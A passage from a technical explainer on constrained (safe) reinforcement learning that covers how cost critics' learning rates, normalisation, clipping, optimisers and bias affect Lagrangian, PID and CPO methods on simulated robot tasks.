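| SafePO documentation, PPO settings | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| SafePO documentation, TRPO settings | none | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| OmniSafe | own setting | one setting for both critics | same as reward critic |
| Satija and colleagues, grid world | none | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Satija and colleagues, simulated robots | tuned | half the policy's rate | one rate for forward and backward critics |
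| Blog post, better version | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |

Neither TRPO nor the grid-world agent has a learning rate for the policy, because TRPO's KL limit determines the size of the step and the grid-world agent picks actions directly from its value estimates. *Safe Policy Optimization*, an overview of the SafePO library, lists 0.001 as the default critic rate without separating PPO from TRPO, which conflicts with the 0.0003 in the documentation. Anyone reproducing a SafePO result should check the rate in the code for the algorithm they are using.

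In OmniSafe's source code, the reward and cost critics share one learning rate setting, so a user who wants different rates has to change the code.

### Rescaling the targets instead

A program can also scale both critics' targets to a similar size. For example, it can divide the cost targets by 100 for training and multiply the critic's predictions by 100 afterwards. A target of 100 becomes 1, which the critic reaches in about 50 steps. The errors in a shared trunk also become comparable, which a higher learning rate for one head does not achieve. The loss of precision remains, because one optimiser step can now move the rescaled prediction by almost 2.

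The right scale changes as the policy improves. PopArt, a method from unconstrained reinforcement learning, tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets and trains the network on (y − μ)/σ. The real prediction is then:

V = σ(w · h + b) + μ

Updating μ and σ would normally change every prediction at once. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer at the same time. If the new values are μ′ and σ′, it sets:

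w′ = (σ/σ′)w

b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

The scale on which the network trains changes, but its real predictions stay the same. The reward and cost critics can each have their own μ and σ.

Normalising the cost signal itself is simpler but has more side effects. Suppose the program divides each cost by the standard deviation of the cost per step. For a policy with 25 unsafe steps in 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.156, so the targets get larger: a cost of 1 becomes 6.4 and a V_C of 2.5 becomes 16. For a safer policy with one unsafe step in 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.032, so the same cost of 1 becomes 32. Dividing by the standard deviation of the discounted total, about 3.4 for the hazard visits described earlier, avoids enlarging the targets and gives a V_C of 0.7.

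The update to the Lagrange multiplier λ still has to use the original costs. If the program compared normalised totals with the limit of 25, a policy exactly at the limit would appear to cost 160. Normalisation can also distort the policy update, because dividing the cost advantages by σ has the same effect as dividing λ by σ. PopArt avoids both problems because it converts the predictions back to the original units.

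According to SafePO's documentation, its developers got inconsistent results from normalising the reward, most clearly in the speed-limited Hopper and Walker2d tasks. The library can also normalise the cost, but the documentation reports no results for this, so cost normalisation needs testing on each task.

### Clipping, penalties and the number of steps

Many programs limit the norm of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared components. If the norm exceeds the limit, the program scales the whole gradient down to the limit. When one limit covers the policy and both critics, a spike in the cost loss also shrinks the gradients of the policy and the reward critic.

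Suppose the gradient norms are 1 for the policy, 3 for the reward critic and 4 for the cost critic. The combined norm is √(1 + 9 + 16) ≈ 5.1, below SafePO's default limit of 40. If a collision then raises the cost critic's norm to 400, clipping multiplies all three gradients by about 0.1, so the reward critic's norm falls from 3 to about 0.3.

With plain gradient descent, the reward critic's step would be ten times smaller. Adam reduces this effect because its running average of gradients, m, is mostly made up of earlier gradients. If those all pointed the same way, the next step shrinks by only about 9%. But that minibatch's reward gradient still gets a tenth of its normal weight, and this happens in the minibatches that contain accidents. Clipping each network's gradients separately avoids the problem.

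Clipping can also help the cost critic. In the earlier example with a single gradient of 400, later steps fell to about 0.3α. If clipping had reduced that gradient to 40, later steps would have stayed at about 0.95α. FSRL applies one clipping limit to the policy and all the critics together, but this option is off by default.

**Value clipping** limits how far a prediction can move during one refit. FSRL's version computes a second prediction that stays within 0.2 of the old one:

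V_clip = V_old + clip(V − V_old, −0.2, 0.2)

The loss is the larger of the squared errors of V and V_clip. Once V has moved more than 0.2 towards its target, V_clip has the larger error and no longer changes with V, so the gradient is zero. In the hazard example, the cost critic predicted 2.0 and the GAE target was 3.78. At 0.2 per batch, the critic would take about nine batches to reach the target, even if the target stayed the same.

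The right threshold for value clipping depends on the scale of the targets. FSRL allows value clipping only when reward normalisation is on, and leaves both off by default. Andrychowicz and colleagues advised against value clipping in their large study of robot control without constraints. Clipping would be particularly risky for a cost critic that has to learn quickly about a new danger.

The effect of a weight penalty also depends on the scale of the critic's loss. The penalty is usually the sum of the squared weights times a coefficient, added to that loss. SafePO's default coefficient is 0.001, and OmniSafe has a similar option. With ordinary rewards or frequent hazards, this penalty is small compared with the prediction error.

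When collisions are rare, a penalty on the squared weights may outweigh the benefit of learning to predict them. With one collision in every ten episodes, learning to predict them lowers the mean squared error by at most about 0.005. The penalty cancels this gain if the squares of the weights needed for the prediction sum to 5 or more. With a common initialisation method, the squared weights of an untrained critic of the default size already sum to about 44. The total loss may therefore be lowest when the critic shrinks its weights and keeps predicting zero. Adam cannot correct this, because it rescales the prediction and penalty gradients together. With the penalty, multiplying the prediction loss by a constant does matter, because it changes the balance between the two terms.

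The number of passes over the batch determines how far the critics can move before the policy gathers new data. SafePO's overview gives a default of 10 passes, which is about 3,100 optimiser steps with minibatches of 64, or 1,600 with minibatches of 128. Ji and colleagues allow 40 passes, which is 12,500 steps. More passes let a slow critic catch up, but also make it more likely to overfit noise.

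FSRL trains the policy and the critics in the same loop, which stops if the policy's KL divergence goes above 0.03. A batch that changes the policy quickly therefore gives the critics less training, even though they then have more to learn. Running the critic updates in a separate loop would prevent this.

Minibatch size matters most when costs are rare. If 1% of the states in a batch come shortly before a collision, 53% of minibatches of 64 contain none of them, compared with 28% of minibatches of 128. The cost gradients therefore alternate in direction between minibatches, which makes Adam take smaller steps. Larger minibatches reduce this alternation, but the optimiser then takes fewer steps per pass over the batch.

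### Older and newer optimisers

Early TRPO implementations often trained their critics with optimisers other than Adam. Schulman and colleagues used a trust region, minimising the squared error on the batch while limiting the average squared change in the predictions, relative to the old critic's error. They solved this problem approximately with the conjugate-gradient method, which TRPO also uses for the policy. Other implementations used L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from recent changes in the gradient.

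Both methods use curvature to set their steps, so multiplying the loss by a constant does not change the steps. Unlike Adam, they can also take a large step towards a distant target. They work best when the loss is computed on the whole batch, so each step takes more computation, and they can overfit the noise in that batch. Current safe reinforcement learning libraries mostly use Adam for the critics, even in TRPO-Lagrangian, which now uses conjugate gradients only for the policy.

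Another weakness of Adam is that its running averages rely on a fairly stable problem, whereas in reinforcement learning the data and targets change with the policy. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) tested resets on Rainbow, an agent that learns from stored data. Resetting both averages, m and v, at every iteration worked best. Resetting only v also helped a lot, but resetting only m did not. The default decay rates explain much of this difference, because old gradients fade from m within tens of steps but affect v for thousands.

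*Adam on Local Time* (2024) keeps both averages and resets only the step count n, a method it calls Adam-Rel. The reset changes the step size through the correction terms 1 − β₁ⁿ and 1 − β₂ⁿ. If gradients suddenly become 100 times larger and stay that way, ordinary Adam's step size peaks at about 6.6α after 12 updates. Resetting n just before the change keeps it close to α. If the gradients do not change, the reset initially reduces the step size to between 0.15α and 0.32α, and it returns to about 0.8α after 1,000 updates.

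Adam-Rel improved PPO's performance over both ordinary Adam and full resets on Craftax-Classic, a survival game, and on a set of 57 Atari games. It could help a cost critic when the policy reaches a new area with many hazards and the critic's gradients suddenly grow. However, each reset slows learning on batches where nothing has changed, which could hurt a critic that is already behind.

Other optimisers adjust groups of weights together. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a Kronecker-factored optimiser, which approximates the curvature of each layer with smaller matrices, and argues that curvature information keeps updates stable when the data change. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) replaced Adam with SOAP, another optimiser of this family, in PPO on the simulated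 Ant and Hopper robots. It found no consistent improvement over five seeds, so an optimiser that is generally better for large networks is not necessarily better for small robot controllers.

SOAP might be more useful in a shared trunk. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) trained a network on two competing losses, one for file size and one for image quality. The two gradients often opposed each other with Adam but were well aligned with SOAP. The paper attributes this to Adam rescaling each weight separately, while the conflict usually involves combinations of weights. Reward and cost losses could conflict in the same way, though image compression has fixed training data and no policy that changes the targets.

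Muon, an optimiser now common for large language models, handles each weight matrix as a whole. *Improved Convergence Rates of Muon Optimizer for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) describes the main step as projecting the update matrix onto its orthogonal factor. This keeps the directions in the matrix but makes their strengths roughly equal. If the cost gradient were 100 times stronger than the reward gradient and the two shared no directions, Muon would give them about equal weight. It could therefore reduce the imbalance between the two losses in a shared trunk, though it would help less if their gradients used the same directions. It would also amplify weak directions that contain only noise.

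The evidence for Muon in reinforcement learning comes from language models. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes training the policy with a version of Muon that has no momentum, so each step depends only on the current batch, but it includes no controlled comparison with other optimisers. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight penalties separately. It concludes that an optimiser has to be judged together with its learning rate, scaling convention and regularisation. Its experiments use GRPO and GiGPO, which compare groups of attempts and train no critic.

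None of this work on resets, curvature or Muon appears to include a cost critic. A first test could keep Adam for the policy and the reward critic and change only the cost critic's optimiser. The learning rate would need to be tuned separately for each candidate optimiser, since the robots in the blog post improved when only the learning rate was changed.

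## How critic outputs and errors reach the policy and the multiplier

A critic's predictions affect the policy through the advantages. In some algorithms they also determine the Lagrange multiplier λ. The harm a prediction error does depends on which of these paths it takes and on how the program scales the advantages.

### The combined advantage

PPO-Lagrangian combines the two advantages of each action into one number:

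A = (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ)

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain that without the divisor 1 + λ, a large λ makes the policy update too large, which can destabilise learning. Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost always add up to 1. At λ = 1.5, for example, they are 0.4 and 0.6.

TRPO's KL limit sets its step size, and Adam cancels any constant factor in the loss, so the divisor mainly helps when λ rises quickly, before Adam's running averages have adjusted.

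Suppose an action has A_R = 1.0 and A_C = 0.8. At λ = 1.5, the combined advantage is (1.0 − 1.2)/2.5 = −0.08, so the policy should choose this action less often. If errors in the cost critic lower A_C to 0.5, the combined advantage becomes (1.0 − 0.75)/2.5 = +0.10, and the update reinforces the unsafe action. The sign flips when A_C falls below A_R/λ ≈ 0.67, so underestimating A_C by 0.14 is enough to reverse the update.

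Single flips are harmless, because advantage estimates are noisy even with a perfect critic and the noise averages out over a batch. A critic does damage when it consistently underestimates the cost of the same kind of action. These errors affect the policy more when λ is high, because the cost advantage has 60% of the weight at λ = 1.5 and 91% at λ = 10. Since λ rises while the policy is over the cost limit, the errors have the most effect after the policy has been over the limit for a while.

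PPO can clip the reward and cost terms separately, as Stooke and colleagues do, or clip the combined advantage. Suppose other gradient steps have pushed the ratio for the example action above 1.2. With separate clipping, the reward term has no gradient there and the cost term pushes the ratio down at full strength, whereas with a single clip only the small difference between the terms, −0.08, pushes it down.

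### Standardising the advantages

Many PPO programs standardise the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If a program does this separately for reward and cost, with standard deviations σ_R and σ_C, the numerator of the combined advantage becomes:

A_R/σ_R − λA_C/σ_C + constant = (1/σ_R) × (A_R − λ(σ_R/σ_C)A_C) + constant

The constant is the same for every action, so it does not change the average gradient. The effective multiplier on cost relative to reward is now λσ_R/σ_C. With σ_R = 1 and σ_C = 0.5, a λ of 1.5 acts like 3. If the policy becomes safer and σ_C falls to 0.1, the same λ acts like 15.

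This scaling works against the constraint. When the robot starts to enter more hazards, σ_C goes up and the effective penalty goes down when it should increase. A batch without any costs is also a problem, because the cost advantages then consist entirely of critic errors, and dividing by their small standard deviation makes them as large as the reward advantages.

OmniSafe's buffer code and OpenAI's original Safety Gym code avoid both problems by centring the cost advantages without rescaling them. Both still rescale the reward advantages, so the effective multiplier is λσ_R, which changes with the spread of the reward advantages but does not depend on how rare the costs are.

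A constant factor would do little harm, because λ would settle at a different value and produce the same penalty. It would still change how fast λ has to move. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing every setting of the multiplier's update rule by 10. Their remedy is to multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' norms:

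β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

Reward and cost then contribute equally at λ = 1. On the Point robot's Goal task, training went almost identically with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. However, if a batch contains almost no costs, β enlarges a cost gradient that is mostly noise, as dividing by σ_C does.

### Measured and predicted costs in the multiplier update

On-policy Lagrangian methods usually update λ from the average cost of complete episodes. Critic bias doesn't enter this calculation, and the changes in λ correct some of the bias in the policy update. Suppose the critic shrinks every cost advantage to 62.5% of its true size, as in the example where 0.8 became 0.5. The robot then exceeds the cost limit and λ rises. Once λ reaches 2.4, the cost term is 2.4 × 0.5 = 1.2, the same as the true advantage would give at λ = 1.5 (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2).

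This works only when the error is the same everywhere. If the critic underestimates the cost of one kind of hazard, λ still rises until the average cost is at the limit, but the robot becomes too cautious around other hazards and still takes too much risk around that one.

Measured costs are noisy, though. If the robot visits hazards at random times for ten steps each, the number of unsafe steps per episode has a standard deviation of about 16 for a policy exactly at the limit. The average over 20 episodes then has a standard error of about 3.5, so λ often changes because of chance.

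Many off-policy methods update λ using the cost critic's prediction instead of measured episode costs, so they don't have to wait for complete episodes. However, this update doesn't correct for bias in the critic. If the cost limit is 25 and the critic predicts 80% of the true cost, λ settles when the prediction reaches 25 and the true cost is about 31.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that the critic's bias in its image-based tasks was large enough to prevent the agent from learning a safe policy, and that standard corrections for such bias did not help. Earlier work had updated λ from the critic's average prediction over stored states. The paper's final algorithm instead updates λ from the undiscounted cost of each training episode, but still trains the policy with the critic.

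### Delay and PID control

λ lags the cost even when the cost is measured exactly, because λ responds to the sum of past violations. In experiments by Stooke and colleagues, the cost overshot or oscillated in most Safety Gym environments, and λ lagged it by a quarter of a cycle. With this lag, λ peaks when the cost has already fallen back to the limit.

They explain this with a continuous-time model. Let x be the policy's parameters, g(x) the excess cost and α the learning rate of λ. For a constraint that must hold exactly, gradient steps on x and λ together give:

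ẍ + Aẋ + αg(x)∇g = 0

This equation describes an object on a spring. The last term pulls x towards the limit, and the matrix A, which comes from the curvature of the reward and cost functions, acts as friction. With little friction, the policy oscillates across the limit. Making λ also respond to the current excess, with strength β_P, changes the friction to A + β_P∇g∇gᵀ. The added term slows movement only in the direction that changes the cost.

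Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control puts this idea into practice. After each batch, the program calculates:

λ = max( K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(J_C − J_C,prev, 0), 0 )

I is the running sum of the excess, which cannot fall below zero, and J_C,prev is the previous batch's cost. With K_P = K_D = 0, this is the ordinary multiplier update. The table shows how λ responds to a falling cost with K_I = 0.01, first without a proportional term and then with K_P = 0.05:

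| Episode cost | Excess over 25 | λ, integral only | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 35 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 20 | −5 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The proportional term strengthens the penalty immediately and reduces it as the cost falls. The derivative term increases the penalty when the cost is rising, even below the limit. It does not respond to falling costs, so it does not weaken the penalty while the policy is recovering.

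The derivative term is sensitive to noise. With a standard error of 3.5 per batch, the difference between two batches has a standard deviation of about 5. Because the rule counts only increases, noise alone would add about 2K_D to λ on average. Stooke and colleagues smooth the proportional and derivative terms to reduce this effect.

Proportional control removed the oscillations at cost limits from 50 to 200 on a task in which the four-legged Doggo robot presses buttons. In four environments, with four runs per setting, it reduced the total cost above the limit over training for every integral gain K_I below 0.1. Adding the derivative term also prevented the initial overshoot on the button task.

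Stooke and colleagues found that a higher K_I made the cost oscillate less, but λ then jumped between extremes from batch to batch and the final return was lower. A plot of the cost can therefore look stable while a fast multiplier disrupts reward learning. The smaller cost oscillations seem to contradict Ji and colleagues, who warn that a high learning rate for λ causes oscillation.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) updates the multiplier with a controller that estimates all the unknown influences on the cost as one disturbance and compensates for them. The paper shows that the ordinary and PID multiplier updates are special cases of this rule. It also reports less oscillation, though so far only in simulation.

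### What Adam does to a violation

When Adam updates λ using the excess cost, a steady excess of 2 raises λ as fast as a steady excess of 200. This prevents λ from becoming huge after a few very unsafe batches, but the rate at which λ rises no longer reflects how serious the violation is.

Adam adds further delay because it averages past gradients. Suppose λ starts at zero with a learning rate of 0.035, and the cost is 23 over the limit for 50 batches and then stays 2 below it. λ reaches 1.75 during the violation. Adam's average is still strongly positive when the violation ends, so λ keeps rising for about 24 more batches and gains another 0.25, even though the policy is already safe.

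λ then falls very slowly, because the average of squared gradients still includes the large violations. It drops by about 0.004 per batch at first, roughly a ninth of the speed at which it rose. Removing the extra 0.25 takes more than 60 batches of a 500-batch run. The plain update would respond to the same slack at once and lower λ by 0.07 per batch, but it would also have raised λ to about 40 during the violation.

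### How CPO uses the cost advantage

CPO, the constrained version of TRPO that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, has no multiplier that accumulates over training. It calculates a new penalty for each update:

1. The program measures the average episode cost and the excess c = J_C − d, which is negative if there is slack.
2. It uses A_R to compute the gradient g of the expected reward and A_C to compute the gradient b of the expected cost. Both describe the effect of a small parameter change x.
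3. It solves a small optimisation problem: maximise g · x, subject to c + b · x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ. The matrix H measures how strongly the parameters affect the policy, and δ is the KL limit.
4. The solution points in the direction H⁻¹(g − νb), where ν is a penalty weight that follows from g, b, c, H and δ.
5. If no step within the KL limit can satisfy the cost constraint, the program ignores reward and reduces the cost as much as the limit allows.
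6. A line search shortens the step if the real KL divergence or the estimated cost turns out to be too high.

Critic errors enter through b, not through the excess c, which is measured and has the sampling noise described above. Both must be in the same units, so if b describes the average cost per step, an excess of 5 per 1,000-step episode becomes 0.005. Treating the cost as linear adds an error that grows with the size of the policy update, and H⁻¹ can only be estimated from samples.

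Consider a policy exactly at its limit, so that c = 0 and the constraint is b · x ≤ 0. If b misses some of the ways an update can raise the cost, maximizing reward will tend to produce updates that raise it in those ways. Suppose each update adds three unsafe steps, and the next removes the measured excess but adds three more. The cost then stays about three above the limit. A Lagrangian method would keep raising λ until this excess disappeared. Stooke and colleagues similarly note that PID control needs its integral term to remove a persistent violation.

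Ray and colleagues also tested CPO in their benchmark on 18 Safety Gym environments, with three seeds each. CPO's excess cost was 59.3% of unconstrained PPO's, compared with 2.6% for PPO-Lagrangian and 1.8% for TRPO-Lagrangian. Its return was 78% of unconstrained PPO's, much higher than that of either Lagrangian method.

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and suggest that these environments are harder than those in earlier tests. Their result contradicts the original CPO paper, which found CPO better at enforcing constraints. They tuned the settings by hand and caution that they may not have found each algorithm's best performance.

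The comparison with TRPO-Lagrangian is the most informative because both algorithms build on TRPO and estimate cost advantages with critics of the same size. Inaccurate critics alone therefore cannot explain the gap between 0.593 and 0.018, so the way CPO uses the critics' output must also matter. CPO's lack of accumulated feedback is a plausible reason for the gap, though the benchmark did not test it.

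The average also hides large differences between robots. CPO's excess was 0.353 for Point and 0.361 for Car, but 1.065 for Doggo, slightly worse than unconstrained PPO. On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward and TRPO-Lagrangian earned only 5% of unconstrained PPO's, so their low costs there are weak evidence that they can solve the task safely.

### Timescale separation and convergence proofs

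Timescale separation, in which the critics learn fastest and λ slowest, goes back to Borkar's 2005 work on constrained actor-critic methods. A typical choice is step sizes that shrink like n^−0.6 for the critics, n^−0.8 for the policy and 1/n for λ, where n counts the updates. The ratio of each slower step size to the faster ones then goes to zero, as the convergence proofs require.

Practical programs use fixed or slowly falling learning rates, so they never reach this regime. In PPO-Lagrangian, much of the separation comes instead from how many steps each component takes. With ten passes and minibatches of 64, a critic takes about 3,100 optimiser steps per batch and λ takes one. This helps the critic keep up, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy has settled before λ moves again. Stooke and colleagues point out that if λ is slowed further, the policy may break the limit many times before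 the penalty takes full effect.

Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show where imperfect learning enters a convergence bound. Let ζ be the learning rate of λ, K the number of updates and G a bound on the size of the constraint violation. The best λ found during training has a Lagrangian value that differs from the optimum by at most:

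‖λ₀ − λ*‖²/(2ζK) + ζG²/2 + (1/K) Σ εₖ

The first term comes from starting at the wrong λ and disappears with enough updates. The second remains as long as ζ is fixed, but updating λ more slowly makes it smaller. In the third, εₖ is the amount by which the policy falls short of the best policy for the current λ. Biased critics would increase εₖ, and this part of the gap would remain as long as the bias did.

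The proof has no explicit term for critic error, and its formulas for εₖ assume that the Lagrangian is strongly convex in the policy's parameters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is generally false in reinforcement learning. Older proofs for actor-critic methods often use critics that are linear in fixed features, for which convergence is much easier to show than for neural networks.

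Chen and colleagues also prove that the average cost over all updates ends up within the limit, but the cost can still oscillate. If the limit is 25, a policy that alternates between costs of 0 and 50 meets it on average but exceeds it half the time.

Single-loop methods take one policy step and one λ step per iteration, with step sizes of a similar order, rather than letting the policy settle between λ steps. Ding and colleagues proved in 2020 that such a method, using natural policy gradients, converges at a known rate in both reward and constraint violation, though again on average over the iterations. In 2023 they added regularisation terms to the Lagrangian, which damp the oscillation and make the final policy itself converge. The strongest of these results assume exact values or gradients, and approximation errors add terms that more iterations do not remove.

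### Learning rates that depend on λ

The best learning rate for the policy also depends on λ. Chen and colleagues held λ fixed while they trained a simulated car. At λ = 1, a policy learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003, but at λ = 5 the order was reversed. A larger λ makes the gradient of the Lagrangian change more quickly as the policy moves, so large steps become riskier. Their theory leads to two rules, which they use in this form:

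rate = 0.001/(λ + 3) or rate = 0.015/(λ + 6)²

As λ rises from 1 to 5, the linear rule lowers the learning rate from 0.00025 to 0.000125, and the quadratic rule lowers it from 0.00031 to 0.00012. Lowering the learning rate differs from dividing the advantage by 1 + λ, because Adam cancels a constant factor in the loss but not a change in its learning rate.

Chen and colleagues tested both rules with a PID multiplier on four tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, another suite of simulated robots, with five seeds and a cost limit of 10. On two tasks, they report better results than with any of four constant rates. On the other two, they report results comparable to those with the best constant rate.

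They then scaled the learning rates by factors from 0.2 to 4 on the car task. Returns varied less across the eight settings with the adaptive rules, which had a standard deviation of about 15, compared with 41 for the constant rate. The adaptive rules did not improve constraint satisfaction. The constant rate and the quadratic rule each met the limit on average in five of the eight settings, and the linear rule in four. The experiments used FSRL, whose PPO-Lagrangian trains the policy and critics with one optimiser. Unless the code separates their learning rates, a high λ also slowed the critics, which makes it harder to tell why returns varied less.

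### Multiplier networks

A single multiplier λ limits only the average cost. To enforce a constraint in every state, some algorithms train a network that outputs a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state. These algorithms can't measure the future cost from every state, so they have to use the cost critic to estimate how much each state violates the constraint.

Multiplier networks tend to be less stable than a single multiplier. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that Lagrangian methods were sensitive to the learning rate of λ. The resulting oscillations were especially strong in feasible actor-critic (FAC), which uses a multiplier network, even though its multiplier had a learning rate of 0.00001, one thirtieth of the cost critic's. Bohez and colleagues had seen the opposite on the Minitaur robot, where a state-dependent multiplier reduced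 the oscillations.

In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute the oscillation to λ lagging behind the policy and give two reasons why a network makes it worse. First, raising λ(s) near a hazard also raises it in safe states nearby, because the network generalises. Second, once the policy avoids a hazard, the training data no longer include it, so the network may stop outputting the penalty it learned there.

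Their method adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, which responds to a violation before λ(s) has caught up. It also trains the multiplier network by regression, like a critic, towards the target:

max( λ(s) + ρF(s), 0 )

F(s) is the predicted future cost and ρ is the strength of the quadratic penalty. Ordinary gradient ascent changes the network's weights, which may change λ(s) by the wrong amount in some states. The regression target directly specifies the intended value of λ(s).

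In this formulation, a state is feasible only if its future cost is zero. The true F(s) is therefore never negative, and the target never falls below the current λ(s) unless the critic predicts a negative cost. If ρ = 10 and the critic predicts 0.02 in a completely safe state, the target rises by 0.2 at every update. The algorithm uses the higher prediction of two cost critics to avoid underestimating danger, which makes such overestimates more likely. An upper limit on ρ slows the rise but doesn't stop it.

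Zhang and colleagues report safer behaviour, higher returns and more stable training than with earlier methods. Their convergence proof does not cover the problem above, because they assume that the networks represent every function exactly. They also assume that reward is concave and future cost is convex in the policy.

### How much of the instability comes from λ

Stooke and colleagues changed only the rule for updating the multiplier λ, and the slow oscillations mostly disappeared. This is good evidence that the multiplier causes them in on-policy training. The image-based experiments are equally direct evidence that the critic is at fault, but only in methods that use its predictions to update λ.

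Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds for each. They picked the best fixed λ for each of two cost limits per task and compared it with gradient and PID updates of λ.

Results varied widely between seeds even when λ was fixed. On the Ant running task with a limit of 400, the best fixed λ gave an average cost of 506 with a standard deviation of 296. The standard deviation was 163 with the gradient update and 132 with the PID update. Results on the other three running tasks also varied less at this limit when λ could adapt. Since λ was constant in the fixed-λ runs, their variation must come from the policy, the critics or the data they happened to collect, and adjusting λ corrected part of it.

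These figures are averages over the last 5% of training, about 88 batches, so they can hide shorter oscillations. They also don't separate critic errors from differences in exploration.

Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is consistently best, but in their results the gradient update met the limit most reliably. Its average cost was within the limit in 12 of the 16 combinations of task and limit, and at most 2.75 above it in the others. The best fixed λ and the PID update each met the limit in nine combinations. On the Point robot's Goal task, the PID update ended at a cost of 27 when the limit was 10.

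This is weak evidence against PID control, because the study used only one PID setting, which changed λ much more slowly than the gradient update did. With K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term, an excess of 5 raises λ by only about 0.0005 per batch. The gradient update had a learning rate of 0.035, so the same excess would raise λ by 0.035 per batch with Adam and by 0.175 without it.

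The right λ also depended strongly on the task and the limit. On the Circle task, lowering the limit below about 20 reduced reward a lot, while raising it above 20 increased reward only a little. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every algorithm at several limits, such as 15 and 40 for the Goal task.

Two short tests can help find the cause in a particular run. The first is to freeze λ. If the cost keeps swinging, the multiplier is not driving the swings. The second is to set λ_GAE to 1 for the cost advantages, which removes nearly all the critic's bias but adds noise. If the average cost or the robot's behaviour around particular hazards then changes clearly over several seeds, the cost critic was probably misleading the policy.

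## Biased cost predictions and how they are corrected

If a cost critic underestimates future costs, dangerous states look safe, so several algorithms deliberately raise its predictions. Whether this helps depends on how large the error is, which states it affects and what causes it.

### Checking a critic

The most direct way to check a cost critic for bias is to freeze the policy, run it for many new episodes, and compare their average discounted cost with the critic's average prediction for the starting states. If the prediction is lower, the critic underestimates the cost. Both numbers need the same discount factor and units, so predictions from a critic trained on normalised costs need to be converted back first.

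The number of episodes determines how small a bias the check can detect. With the random hazard visits of the running example, the discounted cost has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 3.4. The average over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of 0.11, which is small enough to detect a bias of 10%. With only 100 episodes, the standard error is 0.34, which is too large to detect that bias.

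Predictions of rare costs are harder to check. Suppose again that one episode in ten has a collision. With discounting, late collisions add almost nothing, so the average discounted cost from the start is 0.01, and 1,000 episodes contain about ten collisions early enough to affect it much. A critic that always predicts zero is therefore off by 0.01, which is too small to see on a plot scaled for hazard costs and, with 100 episodes, well within the sampling noise.

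An average over starting states can also hide errors that cancel, such as predictions that are too high on open ground and too low beside hazards. If the simulator can save and restore its state, a better check is to restart many episodes from states just before an accident and compare the resulting costs with the predictions.

A cheaper check, explained variance, needs no extra episodes. It compares the critic's predictions with the Monte Carlo totals y in a batch that the critic has not yet trained on:

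explained variance = 1 − Var(y − V_C) / Var(y)

An explained variance of 1 means that the critic's predictions are perfect apart from a possible constant error, and 0 means that they are no better than a constant. Variance ignores the mean, so a critic whose predictions are all 5 too low scores the same as an exact one. If a batch contains no costs, the variance of the cost returns is zero and the formula divides by zero.

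A low score does not prove that the critic is bad, either. If collisions become foreseeable only ten steps ahead, even the best possible critic scores about 0.18 in the example above, because most of the variation comes from steps at which no critic could have predicted the collision. Using GAE targets in place of y can make the score too high, because they contain the critic's own predictions.

### The argument for underestimation

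Gao, Ding and colleagues argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that cost critics systematically underestimate future cost, because choosing the lowest prediction favours negative errors. For example, two actions might both have a true future cost of 2, while the critic's error on each is independently +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The lower of the two predictions is then 1.5 in three cases out of four and 2.5 in the fourth, so it averages 1.75 even though the errors average zero.

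Q-learning trains a critic on the value of the best next action, so its cost target uses the lowest predicted cost among the next actions. Bootstrapping then passes the error in this minimum back to earlier states. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a bias of 0.01 at every step adds up to about 1.

Actor-critic methods take no explicit minimum, so Gao and colleagues adapt an argument from TD3, an off-policy algorithm for problems without constraints. When the policy exceeds its cost limit, the update moves it towards actions with a low predicted cost, which tend to be the ones whose cost the critic underestimates. The derivation assumes a deterministic policy gradient, a small step, and a critic that does not already overestimate the cost of the policy that exact values would have produced.

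The paper tested the claim on CPO and PID Lagrangian, using 1,000 episodes of the current policy to estimate the true discounted cost. Both critics' estimates were consistently too low during training in several environments. The paper shows the size of the bias only as curves.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) make the same argument in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They found that SAC-Lagrangian, a method that trains on stored data, severely underestimated costs relative to an average over 100 episodes.

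### Does the argument apply to on-policy critics?

The critics in CPO and PID Lagrangian predict V_C(s), the cost of continuing with the current policy. Their targets come from actions that this policy took, and no step selects the lowest of several predictions, so the two-action example does not apply directly.

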